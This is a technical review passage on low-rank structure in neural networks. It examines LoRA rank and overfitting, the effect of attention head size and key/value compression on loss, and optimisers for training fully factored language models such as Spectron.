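Single runs can be misleading here too. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) first concluded from single runs on acoustic data that adapters match full fine-tuning only in models above a certain size. The size condition disappeared when every configuration was run three times. In these repeated runs, test performance was flat from rank 4 to rank 64, although the number of trainable parameters rose 16-fold, and only rank 2 did worse.

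*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) offers a theory of when extra rank should hurt. Suppose the ideal update has rank r*, and training finds the rank-r update with the lowest training loss. When r is below r*, the error comes from directions the adapter can't represent. When r is above r*, the error grows in proportion to rd/n, where d is the width of the matrix and n the number of examples, because the extra directions fit noise. Raising the rank from 8 to 64 when r* is 8 would multiply the excess error by eight. With a nuclear-norm penalty, the extra rank should do no harm, because the penalty removes directions the data don't support.

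One of the theorems can't be right as stated. Under it, no method whose output has rank at most r can have an error below the order of rd/n, even if r* is much smaller. But an update of rank r* also has rank at most r, so the bound would cover a method that searches at rank r*, and another theorem in the same paper gives that method an error of order r*d/n. The lower bound should contain r* instead of r. The predicted penalty for excess rank then applies to unregularised training, not to all methods, which is also Arunan J's practical conclusion.

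His 168 fine-tuning runs covered three combinations of small language models and tasks. In all three, validation loss fell and then rose as the rank increased, and in two of them the rise at large ranks was statistically significant (p = 0.016). This is better evidence of overfitting than a single comparison, though overconfident predictions can raise the loss without a matching fall in accuracy.

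### What a frozen network lets an adapter use

The amount of data also limits how much rank an adapter can use. Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved this in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* for training with a nuclear-norm penalty on the update. Let T be the update to one matrix, and let the columns of H be the inputs that this matrix receives during training. If everything before the matrix is frozen, H never changes, and the training loss depends on T only through TH.

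For a single frozen layer, let P be the projection onto the column space of H. Since PH = H, the update TP gives the same outputs on the training data as T. Its rank is at most that of H, and its nuclear norm is no larger than that of T. Hence some best solution has a rank no higher than that of H, and raising the adapter rank beyond that can't lower the penalised training loss. This limit is at least as tight as the one in their general theorem, which only requires r(r + 1)/2 to be at most the output size times the rank of H.

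Softmax attention slightly lowers the limit on the rank that a query or key update needs. Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the part of an update that does this doesn't affect the loss. Each training text of k tokens therefore contributes at most k − 1 directions to the update. With four texts of 20 tokens, a query update never needs a rank above 76. With 100 such texts the count is 1,900, and only the head size limits the rank.

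They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose heads have size 128, by adapting the query projection of one head in each of two layers. They trained on either 100 or four examples. Runs with ranks below the predicted threshold reached a higher training loss, while those at or above it had nearly identical losses, close to that of full fine-tuning. With 100 examples the predicted threshold was the head size itself, so only the runs with four examples test the new part of the theory. They ran each configuration once and measured only training loss.

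The theorem guarantees that a good low-rank solution exists, but not that training will find it, and the paper includes an example in which training can get stuck at a worse solution at any rank. The theorem also does not show that a lower rank improves results on new data, though it does give a reason to expect little benefit from large ranks when there are very few training examples.

### Separating rank from parameter count

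In most of these experiments the parameter count changes along with the rank. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes its four adapters, of rank 4 to 32, as differing only in rank. Their trainable parameters rose from 4.5 million to 35.8 million, however, so the steady fall in training loss could come from either. The designs differ in what they hold fixed:

| Design | Example | What changes besides rank |
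|---|---|---|
| Vary the inner width | Gülbahar and colleagues' embedding sweep | Parameter count |
| Compare with a narrower dense model of equal size | Winata and colleagues | Width of the other layers |
| Put equal-sized adapters in different layers | Tan and colleagues | Which matrices training can adjust |
| Keep the full inner width and penalise the nuclear norm | Kliegl and colleagues | Size of the remaining singular values |

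Neither rank nor parameter count alone determines an adapter's capacity, which also depends on the layers it is applied to. Tan and colleagues compared three adapters with about 37,000 parameters each. The rank-8 adapter on the attention projections stored 2.03 bits per parameter, compared with 3.06 for the rank-5 adapter on the feed-forward projections and 2.99 for the rank-3 adapter on both. On real data, Thinking Machines Lab also found that attention-only adapters of rank 256 did worse than feed-forward adapters of rank 128 with about the same number of parameters.

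Kliegl and colleagues' first stage comes closest to isolating the effect of rank. The matrices with lower effective rank were in the factored model, which had 29.8 million parameters against the dense model's 21.7 million, so fewer parameters cannot explain any advantage of the low-rank penalty. The best error rates with the low-rank and ordinary penalties were about the same. The gain in *FLiP* from factors of full inner width is a different effect, because such factors do not limit the rank.

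A direct test of a hard cap on rank would use a low-rank matrix with about as many parameters as a dense one. The 32,768 × 384 vocabulary matrix could be replaced by three factors of sizes 32,768 × 384, 384 × 192 and 192 × 384. These hold 12.73 million parameters, slightly more than the dense matrix, and their product has rank at most 192. If this model scored like the ordinary factored one, the cap would explain the gain. If it scored like the dense one, the more likely cause would be the parameter count or the effect of the extra factors on training. The opposite control is a full-rank matrix with few parameters, which Kronecker products can provide.

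## Experiments on the rank of attention heads

The size of an attention head limits the rank of its scores, so experimenters can lower that limit by using smaller heads, without adding a new factorisation. The head size is usually the hidden size divided by the number of heads, so splitting a layer into more heads lowers the maximum rank of each head's scores without changing the layer's parameter count, whereas in most embedding and adapter sweeps the parameter count changes with the rank.

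### Head size in BERT

In 2020, Bhojanapalli and colleagues used this rule to test their theorem that a head smaller than the text length cannot produce every attention pattern. They trained three versions of BERT-large, which has 24 layers and a hidden size of 1,024, each with a different number of heads. Each version had 336 million parameters.

| Heads | Head size | SQuAD score | MNLI accuracy |
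|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 16 | 64 | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 90.45 | 84.4 |

Only the eight-head model met the theorem's threshold for BERT's 128-token pretraining texts, and it scored best. But reducing the head size from 128 to 32 lowered the SQuAD score by only 0.44 points, about three times the uncertainty of a single score, even though a head of size 32 can exactly match almost no pattern over 128 tokens.

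The number of heads changed along with their size, so the 32-head model may have done worse because it had too many heads. Bhojanapalli and colleagues separated the two effects by dropping the usual rule that the head size equals the hidden size divided by the number of heads. They set the hidden size to 512 and varied the head size and the number of heads independently.

| Heads | Head size | Parameters | SQuAD score | MNLI accuracy |
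|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 130M | 88.53 | 82.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 142M | 89.51 | 83.4 |
| 8 | 128 | 168M | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 218M | 90.33 | 83.9 |
| 16 | 128 | 218M | 90.43 | 83.9 |
| 32 | 128 | 319M | 90.95 | 84.9 |

They conclude that head size is an important control on capacity. But larger heads also have more parameters, and the two models with 218 million parameters suggest that the parameter count matters more. Starting from eight heads of size 128, doubling the head size gave the same scores as doubling the number of heads, within the uncertainty. Rank seems to matter separately from parameter count only for the narrowest heads. Going from size 32 to 64 added one point on SQuAD with 12 million more parameters, while going from 64 to 128 added 0.1 points with 26 million more.

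The paper mainly compares models with heads of size 128 to the standard 16-head BERT-large. The 319-million-parameter model beat it by 0.34 points on SQuAD with half the hidden size. It beat the eight-head BERT-large, the best version, by 0.06 points on SQuAD but trailed it by 0.1 points on MNLI. The smaller hidden size is still useful for systems that store a model's output vectors, such as search engines.

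Bhojanapalli and colleagues also trained six-layer language models on sentences of up to 256 tokens. One group had a hidden size of 256 and between 4 and 70 heads of size 32. The other followed the usual rule for head size, with hidden sizes from 256 to 512. At equal parameter counts, the first group had lower perplexity. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because heads of size 32 are far below the threshold of 256 and smaller than the size-64 heads of an ordinary model with a hidden size of 512 and eight heads.

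The difference may come from how the parameters are allocated. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one vocabulary matrix takes 16.4 million parameters at hidden size 512 and 8.2 million at 256, so the narrower model can use the saved parameters for attention. Increasing the head size by using fewer heads did not help, so a model needs enough heads as well as large enough ones.

### A task that needs large heads

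Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, found a much sharper threshold on a synthetic task, in-context linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden vector w. The model receives random points x, each followed by the value w·x, and must predict the value for a new point. The prompt contains 2n points, where n is the number of coordinates in each point.

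Six-layer transformers with eight heads were trained at many combinations of hidden size and head size. Models of every size reached high accuracy once the head size was close to n, and failed otherwise.

The points in this task are spread evenly over all n directions, so any narrower projection loses information about how similar two points are. The natural score for a pair of points is their inner product, which corresponds to a full-rank score matrix. Other heads can cover the directions that one head misses, but each head applies its own softmax, so the layer can't add their partial scores before normalising. Kuang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Noah Amsel and others that an attention layer can't find the nearest neighbour of a point on a sphere, even approximately, unless the head size is of the order of the number of dimensions. This limit is stronger than Bhojanapalli's theorem,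 which concerns exact patterns.

Text needs fewer dimensions, because its tokens come from a finite vocabulary and nearly perpendicular vectors are enough to tell them apart.

Full rank alone was not enough to solve the regression task. In one comparison, eight ordinary heads failed even at a hidden size of 512. A single head as wide as the hidden size, which has no rank limit, learned it at 512, while eight heads with a different kind of score matrix needed only 256.

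The score matrix is a block tensor-train matrix, which has few parameters but full rank. It is the product of two block-diagonal matrices with a fixed shuffle of the coordinates between them. The first matrix mixes coordinates within small groups, the shuffle spreads the results across groups, and the second matrix mixes them again. At a hidden size of 256, with 16 blocks in each matrix, the head needs 8,192 parameters for a score matrix of rank 256, while an ordinary head of size 32 needs 16,384 for a rank of 32.

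Kuang and colleagues also tested multi-level low-rank matrices. Each is the sum of a low-rank matrix for the whole vector and separate low-rank matrices for its halves, quarters and so on. With rank 8 at each of four levels, such a matrix has the same 16,384 parameters as the ordinary head but a rank of up to 120.

Both kinds of matrix gave lower errors than standard attention for the same training compute. The block tensor-train head has fewer parameters but needs more computation to compare tokens, because the vectors it compares are as long as the hidden size. At a hidden size of 256, each pair of tokens takes 256 multiply-adds instead of 32. In a timed comparison of small models, the unoptimised code took 1.35 times as long to train. The paper gives error bars only for points with 16 coordinates, but the threshold appears at the larger input sizes too.

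### Head size in language modelling

Kuang and colleagues write that language modelling does not seem to suffer from the low-rank bottleneck, and one of their experiments supports this. They trained six-layer models with heads of size 64 to predict text character by character, with 1,024 characters of context. Their variant of attention compares characters in different halves of the context using only 32 of the 64 dimensions. Pairs in the same half use a few more, pairs in the same quarter more still, and only pairs in the same block of eight characters use all 64. Computing the scores this way takes about 60% of the usual multiply-adds. At hidden sizes from 256 to 768, the variant had a lower validation loss than standard attention for the same compute.

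*Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) studies a replacement for softmax attention. As a control, it includes language models with ordinary softmax attention and progressively smaller heads. Each figure is an average over five random seeds.

| Head size | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.67 |
| 16 | 8.83 |
| 8 | 8.96 |
| 4 | 9.18 |
| 2 | 9.41 |

Perplexity rises with each reduction in head size, but cutting head size sixteenfold raises it by only 8.5%. Unlike the regression task, this experiment shows no threshold, and even heads of size two remain useful, as the example of tokens on a circle would suggest. Smaller heads also have fewer parameters, which may account for part of the increase. The oscillator design with the same rank limit as the smallest heads had a perplexity of 10.91, so the limit on rank explains only about a third of its perplexity gap to full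 softmax attention.

### Compressed keys and values at four model sizes

O'Neill and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They trained models of 128 million, 1.2 billion, 2.5 billion and 6.3 billion parameters on educational web text, changing only the attention layer. They used 100 billion tokens for the smallest models and 50 billion for the others. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

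| Design | 128M | 1.2B | 2.5B | 6.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.903 | 2.530 | 2.389 | 2.319 |
| Grouped-query | 2.918 | 2.536 | 2.397 | 2.354 |
| Multi-query | 2.929 | 2.573 | 2.408 | 2.304 |
| Latent | 2.901 | 2.564 | 2.392 | 2.377 |
| Shared plus residual | 2.893 | 2.509 | 2.376 | 2.288 |

Their own shared-plus-residual design has the lowest loss at every size, beating standard attention by 0.010 to 0.031. These gaps are small, but loss falls slowly late in training. At 2.5 billion parameters, the residual design reaches the other designs' final losses with 18% to 30% less training.

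Latent attention matches standard attention at 128 million and 2.5 billion parameters but trails it by 0.034 at 1.2 billion and 0.058 at 6.3 billion. Rank does not explain this pattern, because latent attention did worst in the largest model, which had the loosest rank limit. The latent width there was a quarter of the hidden size, compared with a sixth in the three smaller models.

To see the effect of rank within each design, O'Neill and colleagues varied the residual rank and the latent width in the 128M model.

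| Design | Setting | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query (residual rank 0) | – | 2.929 |
| Shared plus residual | rank 8 | 2.908 |
| Shared plus residual | rank 16 | 2.905 |
| Shared plus residual | rank 32 | 2.896 |
| Shared plus residual | rank 64 | 2.888 |
| Shared plus residual | rank 128 | 2.877 |
| Latent | width 128 | 2.901 |
| Latent | width 192 | 2.898 |
| Latent | width 384 | 2.894 |
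| Standard | – | 2.903 |

The loss falls with every increase in rank or width. The paper gives a single result for each setting, but random variation much larger than a few thousandths would probably have broken this pattern somewhere. With about 780 training tokens per parameter, the model could hardly overfit, so greater capacity is the natural explanation for the trend.

But capacity does not explain why the residual design beats standard attention. At rank 128, the head size, the shared matrix plus the residual can be any 768 × 128 matrix, so the model can represent exactly the same attention layers as the standard one, yet its loss is 0.026 lower. At lower ranks it can represent only some of those layers, but from rank 32 upwards it still does better. The gain must come from how the factored form trains, or from the standard run doing worse than usual by chance.

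The training recipe is a plausible cause, because O'Neill and colleagues used the same optimiser settings for every design. They found that the key projections in their design grew to between three and seven times the norm of those in standard attention. The model normalises keys after projecting them, so the projection's norm doesn't affect the scores, but a training step of a given length turns a larger projection less. The same learning rate may therefore suit the factored form better than the standard form. Tuning the learning rate separately for each design would test this.

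### The order at 6.3 billion parameters

At the largest size, multi-query attention has a lower loss than standard attention, and its loss is 0.050 lower than that of grouped-query attention with two groups. A model with two groups could copy the multi-query model exactly by learning the same matrices twice, so it has at least as much capacity. If sharing helped by reducing overfitting, the two-group model's loss should have been between those of the multi-query and standard models, but it was higher than both.

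The most likely explanations are random variation between runs and settings that suited some designs better than others. Either could produce gaps of about 0.05 at this size, which is more than the residual design's lead of 0.031 over standard attention.

The designs ranked in a more expected order on benchmarks than on loss. After further training on instructions, questions and mathematics problems, the 6.3B multi-query model, which had the second-best loss, had the lowest average over five tests at 33.4%, compared with 36.3% for grouped-query, 38.8% for standard attention and 40.2% for the residual design.

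The gap is widest on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Multi-query attention scored 2.4%, 3.7% and 4.3% at the three sizes tested, compared with 8.8%, 13.4% and 14.6% for standard attention. Because the gap appears at all three sizes, it is better evidence than any single difference in loss that strongly limiting keys and values does harm. The residual design also scored slightly below standard attention on this test at the two larger sizes.

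### Regularisation in long texts

O'Neill and colleagues also compared the designs on texts of 8,192 tokens, using models with 512 million parameters and a hidden size of 1,536. Every compressed design beat standard attention. The table orders them by how many independent directions all the keys in a layer can span together.

| Design | Limit on key directions | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query | 128 | 2.728 |
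| Latent, width 256 | 256 | 2.714 |
| Grouped-query, four groups | 512 | 2.704 |
| Shared plus residual, rank 51 | 740 | 2.665 |
| Standard | 1,536 | 2.740 |

They suggest that compression may act as a regulariser in long texts, but the evidence for this is thin. The models were trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so they had little opportunity to overfit. The 6.3B models were trained on only eight tokens per parameter, and among these the grouped-query and latent designs did worse than standard attention. The paper's results table for long texts also omits training losses, which would show whether the standard model fitted its training text more closely than the others.

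Among the four compressed designs, the loss falls as the rank limit rises, as it would if capacity mattered. Only the standard model breaks this pattern, with a higher loss than all four. A single poor run of the standard model, from bad luck or an unsuitable learning rate, would explain this result, and repeated runs would settle the question.

### Other comparisons of compressed attention

Klein and colleagues found the opposite at half that text length. When they trained versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on texts of 4,096 tokens, standard attention did best by a wide margin.

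| Design | Limit on key directions | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,048 | 2.55 |
| Grouped-query, eight groups | 512 | 2.61 |
| Grouped-query, two groups | 128 | 2.63 |
| Multi-query | 64 | 2.64 |
| Latent, width 128 | 128 | 2.68 |
| Latent, width 64 | 64 | 2.69 |
| Latent, width 32 | 32 | 2.75 |

Within each family of designs, loss rises as the limit tightens. But multi-query attention has a lower loss than latent attention, even when latent attention has twice as many key directions. Compressing the queries may account for much of this difference, since the latent models factor them at the same width as the keys, while multi-query attention leaves them dense. Tucker attention, which also compresses the output projection, reached a loss of 2.65 with factors of width 128 and about a third of the latent model's attention parameters.

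In their smaller GPT-2 models without rotary position embeddings, grouped-query attention had a lower loss with two groups (2.869) than with four (2.896). With rotary embeddings, four groups had the lower loss (2.851 against 2.872). Standard attention had the lowest loss in both settings, at 2.861 without rotary embeddings and 2.831 with them. Each model was trained from only one seed, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 are weak evidence.

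Latent attention with a single latent for keys and values was also unstable in these runs and could diverge at latent widths of 128 or less. All designs used the same training settings, so part of this design's higher loss may come from unstable training rather than a lack of rank.

Mehta and colleagues tested much stronger compression on a small model with nine layers and a hidden size of 512. They trained it on 100,000 short synthetic children's stories and gave each head its own latents. The standard model, which did not use rotary embeddings, had a validation loss of 2.147.

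| Latent width as a share of head size | Loss without rotary embeddings | Loss with rotary embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no compression) | 2.216 | 2.102 |
| 1/2 | 2.194 | 2.154 |
| 1/4 | 2.298 | 2.241 |
| 1/8 | 2.443 | 2.368 |
| 1/16 | 2.716 | 2.547 |
| 1/32 | 3.142 | 2.891 |

One study concludes that latent attention of half width, with rotary embeddings, nearly matches standard attention. The comparison favours latent attention, because the standard model had no rotary embeddings and would probably have done better with them too. In the GPT-2 experiments of Klein and colleagues, adding rotary embeddings lowered the loss of standard attention by about 1%.

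The first row is a useful control because its latents are as wide as the head, so the model can represent the same attention layers as the standard one. Its loss was nevertheless 3.2% higher without rotary embeddings. O'Neill and colleagues found that an equally unrestricted factored form had a loss 0.9% lower than the standard one. Factoring can therefore raise or lower the loss even when it does not limit rank, by as much as the moderate rank limits in these experiments do.

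This small model is also a better test of regularisation. Training ran for 50,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences of 512 tokens, or 3.3 billion tokens. Even if every story filled a whole sequence, the model would have gone through its training text about 64 times. A tighter rank limit should help most under these conditions, but it helped only once, at half width without rotary embeddings. That gain of 0.022 comes from a single pair of figures.

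When the width was below an eighth of the head size, the models produced repetitive or nearly random text. Mehta and colleagues call this a phase transition and contrast it with the gradual decline reported for DeepSeek-V2, a much larger model from 2024. However, the loss they measured rises more smoothly than that term suggests, and each halving of the width increases it by more than the one before.

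Larger models may tolerate extra sharing better. *GQLA* (2026) adds sharing between groups of query heads to latent attention. With eight query heads per group, its training loss exceeded that of plain latent attention by 0.018 at the smallest scale tested and by 0.004 at the largest. Training loss measures how well a model fits its training data, so these results don't show whether the extra sharing affects performance on new text.

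## Experiments on training with every layer factored

Factoring every projection in a network saves far more than factoring only the embeddings or attention heads, but it makes training harder, because an ordinary optimiser can change the product of two factors by much more than it would change a dense matrix. Speech and image researchers encountered milder versions of this problem before it became an obstacle in language models.

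### Projection layers in recurrent networks

An LSTM keeps a vector of memory cells and uses learned gates to control what enters, stays in and leaves them. At each time step, four square matrices multiply the previous output, so an LSTM with n cells has 4n² recurrent parameters. *Long Short-Term Memory Recurrent Neural Network Architectures for Large Scale Acoustic Modeling* (Sak, Senior and Beaufays, 2014) adds an r × n matrix that compresses the n cell outputs to r numbers. The next time step and the output layer receive only those r numbers. Each square matrix thus becomes the product of its own n × r factor and an r × n factor that all four share.

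With 2,048 cells, r = 512 and about 14,000 output targets, a layer of this kind and its output layer have 13 million parameters, compared with 46 million without the projection. Sak and colleagues trained several designs on 1,900 hours of voice-search recordings. A network with two projected layers and 13 million parameters had a word error rate of 10.7%, compared with 10.8% for a network of the same size with five unprojected layers and 11.3% for a feed-forward network with 85 million parameters.

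The projection did not prevent overfitting, because it freed parameters for more memory cells. A single projected layer with 2,048 cells labelled 71.8% of audio slices correctly on the training data and 67.3% on held-out speech, a gap of 4.5 points. An unprojected layer with the same number of parameters had only 750 cells and a gap of 2.2 points, though it was less accurate on both sets. With 6,000 cells and r = 800, the projected layer's gap grew to 7.6 points. Sak and colleagues reduced the gap by stacking more layers.

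Lu, Sindhwani and Sainath (2016), in *Learning Compact Recurrent Neural Networks*, used shared factors throughout a five-layer LSTM. Inner widths of 100 in the first four layers and 200 in the last cut the model from 9.12 million parameters to 2.41 million, while the word error rate on noisy speech rose from 33.1% to 33.6%. Replacing some factors in the bottom layer with structured matrices, which repeat their entries in a fixed pattern, lowered the error rate to 33.4% and the parameter count to 2.23 million.

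Lu and colleagues tested a much tighter rank limit in a simpler recurrent network. Reducing three matrices in the first two layers to rank 5 raised the error rate from 43.5% to 54.6%. Structured matrices with the same number of parameters reached 48.4%. Sharing factors between layers, with inner widths of 100 and 200, matched the original 43.5% with a third of the parameters. Lu and colleagues suggest that sharing also makes training easier, because the shared factor receives gradients by two routes, one of them closer to the output.

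### Initial values and weight decay

Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, tried to make factored training behave like the dense training that engineers had already tuned. They changed two things:

- **Spectral initialisation** draws a dense random matrix in the usual way, truncates its SVD to rank r, and gives each factor the square roots of the kept singular values. The product starts with the same largest singular value as the dense matrix. For a large square matrix, keeping a quarter of the directions retains about 62% of the sum of squared entries.
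- **Frobenius decay** shrinks the product ABᵀ instead of the separate factors, which avoids the nuclear-norm penalty.

They tested both on image classifiers with about a tenth of the original parameters. These are accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | ResNet32, double width | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, full size | 75.41% | 73.42% |
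| Factored, ordinary recipe | 72.71% | 62.32% |
| With spectral initialisation | 71.71% | 63.77% |
| With Frobenius decay | 71.85% | 64.07% |
| With both | 74.41% | 65.61% |

In the ResNet, each change hurt on its own, but the changes helped when combined. The VGG network performed far worse than its dense version with every recipe, so a better recipe does not always make up for the low rank.

Frobenius decay probably works here by changing how far each training step turns the weight matrices, rather than by limiting capacity. Most layers in these networks normalise their outputs, so the size of a weight matrix has no other effect, as with the normalised keys in O'Neill and colleagues' models. Khodak and colleagues trained a network without decay but rescaled its factors after every step to the size they had under Frobenius decay. Its loss and accuracy closely followed those of the network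 trained with decay.

In a small translation transformer, Frobenius decay on the attention products improved the full-size model but not the compressed one. Spectral initialisation greatly improved the compressed model, mostly through its linear layers. Later work on factored language models, including that of Wei, Janson and colleagues, adopted spectral initialisation.

### Factored feed-forward layers

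In *Investigating Low-Rank Training in Transformer Language Models*, Wei, Moalla and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 110 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text. They factored every feed-forward layer except the first, which they kept dense because factoring it hurt performance significantly. A rank of half the hidden size leaves 63% of a feed-forward layer's parameters, and a quarter of the hidden size leaves 32%. The table gives the perplexity of each model after training on the same text as its dense counterpart.

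| Size of dense model | Dense | Rank half the hidden size | Rank a quarter of the hidden size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110M | 25.97 | 27.16 | 29.22 |
| 335M | 18.29 | 19.12 | 20.60 |
| 729M | 14.29 | 14.82 | 15.69 |
| 1,274M | 12.46 | 12.86 | 13.55 |

Factoring raised perplexity at every model size, but by less in larger models. With the rank set to half the hidden size, the increase fell from 4.6% in the smallest model to 3.2% in the largest. The ranks grew with the models, so this trend fits the evidence from output layers that the number of directions kept matters more than the fraction kept. In the largest model, setting the rank to a quarter of the hidden size cut training operations by 39% but training time by only 26%.

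Factoring reduces the operations needed per token, so a factored model can be trained on more text with the same number of operations. Wei and colleagues trained a factored model with 464 million parameters on 22.3 billion tokens, which took as many operations as training a dense model with 729 million parameters on 14.6 billion. The factored model reached a perplexity of 14.27 and the dense model 14.29. In a similar but smaller pair, the factored model had 219 million parameters and reached 17.89, while the dense model had 335 million and reached 18.29. The factored models also had narrower attention and wider feed-forward layers, so the rank limit was not the only difference, but these results suggest that a factored model can match a dense one with about a third fewer parameters and the same number of training operations.

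### Why the updates grow

Let a training step change the factors by ΔA and ΔB. Expanding (A + ΔA)(B + ΔB)ᵀ and subtracting ABᵀ gives the change in the projection:

ΔW = ΔA Bᵀ + A ΔBᵀ + ΔA ΔBᵀ.

In a dense layer, the optimiser controls ΔW directly. In a factored layer it controls only ΔA and ΔB, and the current factors then multiply them. Let ‖A‖ now stand for the spectral norm of A. If ΔA and ΔB both have spectral norm ρ, then

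‖ΔW‖ ≤ ρ(‖A‖ + ‖B‖) + ρ².

This limits how far a single step can move the layer's output, since the output for an input x changes by ΔW x. With ρ = 0.02 and both norms equal to 2, the bound is 0.0804, about four times the size of either factor's step.

Rescaling the factors against each other can raise this bound without changing W. Multiplying A by 4 and dividing B by 4 makes the norms 8 and 0.5 and the bound 0.1704. Janson and colleagues attribute the instability of factored training to this freedom to rescale, which lets the factors grow without affecting the loss.

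The freedom to rescale the factors against each other cannot be the whole explanation. It lets them become unbalanced but does not push them to, and very small steps of plain gradient descent preserve their balance. Rescaling also leaves W unchanged, whereas Janson and colleagues found that the norm of W grew explosively under AdamW. The updates are just as large when the factors grow together as when they drift apart.

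Their measurements support the more general point that updates to the product become too large. In the output projection of one attention layer, the spectral norm of ΔW was 10 to 30 times as large in factored training as in dense training, both with AdamW. A factored model with 94 million parameters diverged at a learning rate of 0.01 and converged slowly at 0.001.

### Spectron, step by step

Spectron, the method that Janson and colleagues propose, chooses the size of ΔA and ΔB so that ΔW stays within a fixed limit η, the learning rate. Each training step has four parts:

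1. Compute the gradients of the loss with respect to A and B, and average each with those of earlier steps.
2. Orthogonalise both averages. If an average has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, replace it with UVᵀ, which sets every singular value to 1. Five rounds of a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration do this approximately, using only matrix multiplications.
3. Estimate ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ by power iteration. This multiplies a stored vector by the matrix's transpose and then by the matrix, rescaling it to length one each time, so that it turns towards the direction of strongest stretching. One round per step is enough in practice because the factors change slowly and the vector carries over.
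4. Multiply both orthogonalised updates by η / (‖A‖ + ‖B‖ + 1) and subtract them from A and B.

When ρ is below 1, ρ² is smaller than ρ, so the bound on ΔW implies that ‖ΔW‖ is at most ρ(‖A‖ + ‖B‖ + 1). Setting this bound equal to η and solving for ρ gives the formula in the last part. The table applies the formula with η = 0.02.

| ‖A‖ | ‖B‖ | Bound on ‖ΔW‖ if both factor steps are 0.02 | Spectron's factor step | Bound on ‖ΔW‖ with Spectron |
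|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.0804 | 0.0040 | 0.0160 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.1704 | 0.0021 | 0.0179 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.4004 | 0.00095 | 0.0190 |

When A and B both have norm 2, the step is 0.02 / 5 = 0.004, and the update to W is at most 0.004 × 4 + 0.004² ≈ 0.016, or 80% of the limit. The other 20% goes unused because the 1 in the denominator leaves far more room than the product ΔA ΔBᵀ needs. The 1 also stops the factor steps from becoming very large when both factors are close to zero.

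The guarantee is only approximate in practice. With Janson and colleagues' coefficients, Newton–Schulz iteration can leave singular values as high as about 1.2. Power iteration can underestimate a norm but never overestimate it. When the factors are large and the bound is nearly tight, an update could therefore exceed η by about 20%, which is small compared with the 10- to 30-fold excess that the method is meant to prevent.

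The first two parts are the same as in Muon, an optimiser that developers also use for dense models. To see how much the scaling adds, Janson and colleagues trained the 94M factored model for 1,800 steps with each part switched on or off.

| Orthogonalise | Scale by the norms | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6.95 |
| No | Yes | 3.18 |
| Yes | No (Muon) | 3.04 |
| Yes | Yes (Spectron) | 3.00 |

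Either component is enough to make training work, and Muon alone gives most of the improvement. Scaling by the norms lowers the loss by another 0.04, which reduces perplexity by about 3%.

### Comparison with other factored models

Janson and colleagues factored three Llama-style models, leaving only the vocabulary projections dense, and trained them on web text. They compared Spectron with AdamW and with self-guided training, which Wei and colleagues introduced in a companion paper. Self-guided training runs a dense matrix W beside the factors and computes

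αWx + (1 − α)A(Bx),

where α falls gradually from 1 to 0. The dense matrix supplies stable gradients early on, and the factors gradually take over its role. Using it for half of training adds about 25% to the number of operations, and the dense matrix takes up memory for as long as it is in use.

| Factored model | AdamW | Self-guided | Spectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94M | 26.43 | 24.17 | 21.86 |
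| 297M | 15.54 | 15.53 | 14.62 |
| 454M | 14.57 | 13.70 | 12.11 |

Spectron had the lowest perplexity at every model size, 6% to 12% below self-guided training and 6% to 17% below AdamW. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, the largest model scored 40.1% with Spectron and about 34% to 35% with the other two methods. Janson and colleagues searched over learning rates and weight decay for every configuration, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gaps.

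However, the table has no column for Muon, and the comparison of components suggests that Muon would come close to Spectron. Janson and colleagues found that Muon performed worse than AdamW when each was combined with self-guided training. The results are strong evidence for orthogonalised updates in factored models, but weaker evidence for the particular scaling rule.

The rank limit in these models is looser than the paper's rank ratio of 0.25 suggests, because the ratio applies to the length of a matrix's input, and the last matrix in a feed-forward layer has a longer input than output. The published parameter counts fit a feed-forward width of 2,048 at hidden size 768. With that width, the last matrix has an inner width of 512, out of a possible rank of 768, and 92% as many parameters as the dense version.

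This affects how to read a test of three ratios on the smallest model. The dense version had a validation loss of 3.070. With Spectron, the factored version reached 3.084 at a ratio of 0.25, 3.028 at 0.4 and 3.013 at 0.5, beating the dense version at the two higher ratios. But by the same rule, the transformer blocks would hold 84% as many parameters as dense ones at 0.4 and 105% as many at 0.5. The last feed-forward matrix would have no rank limit at either ratio, because its inner width would exceed 768. These two results show that factoring with a good optimiser can help training, as in the overparameterised attention layers of O'Neill and colleagues, but they are weak evidence about the effect of low rank.

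In the other direction the limit is sharp. At a ratio of 0.125, perplexity after 1,800 steps was 42.65, compared with 20.26 at 0.25.

### Comparison with dense models

In Janson and colleagues' main result, a factored model with 454 million parameters reached the same validation loss as a dense model with 780 million, using the same number of training operations. The factored model has 42% fewer parameters, and since operations per token are roughly proportional to parameter count, it also needs about 42% fewer operations per token to run.

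The two models trained on different amounts of text. A training run takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so with the same compute the smaller model could train on 15.6 billion tokens and the dense model on 9.1 billion.

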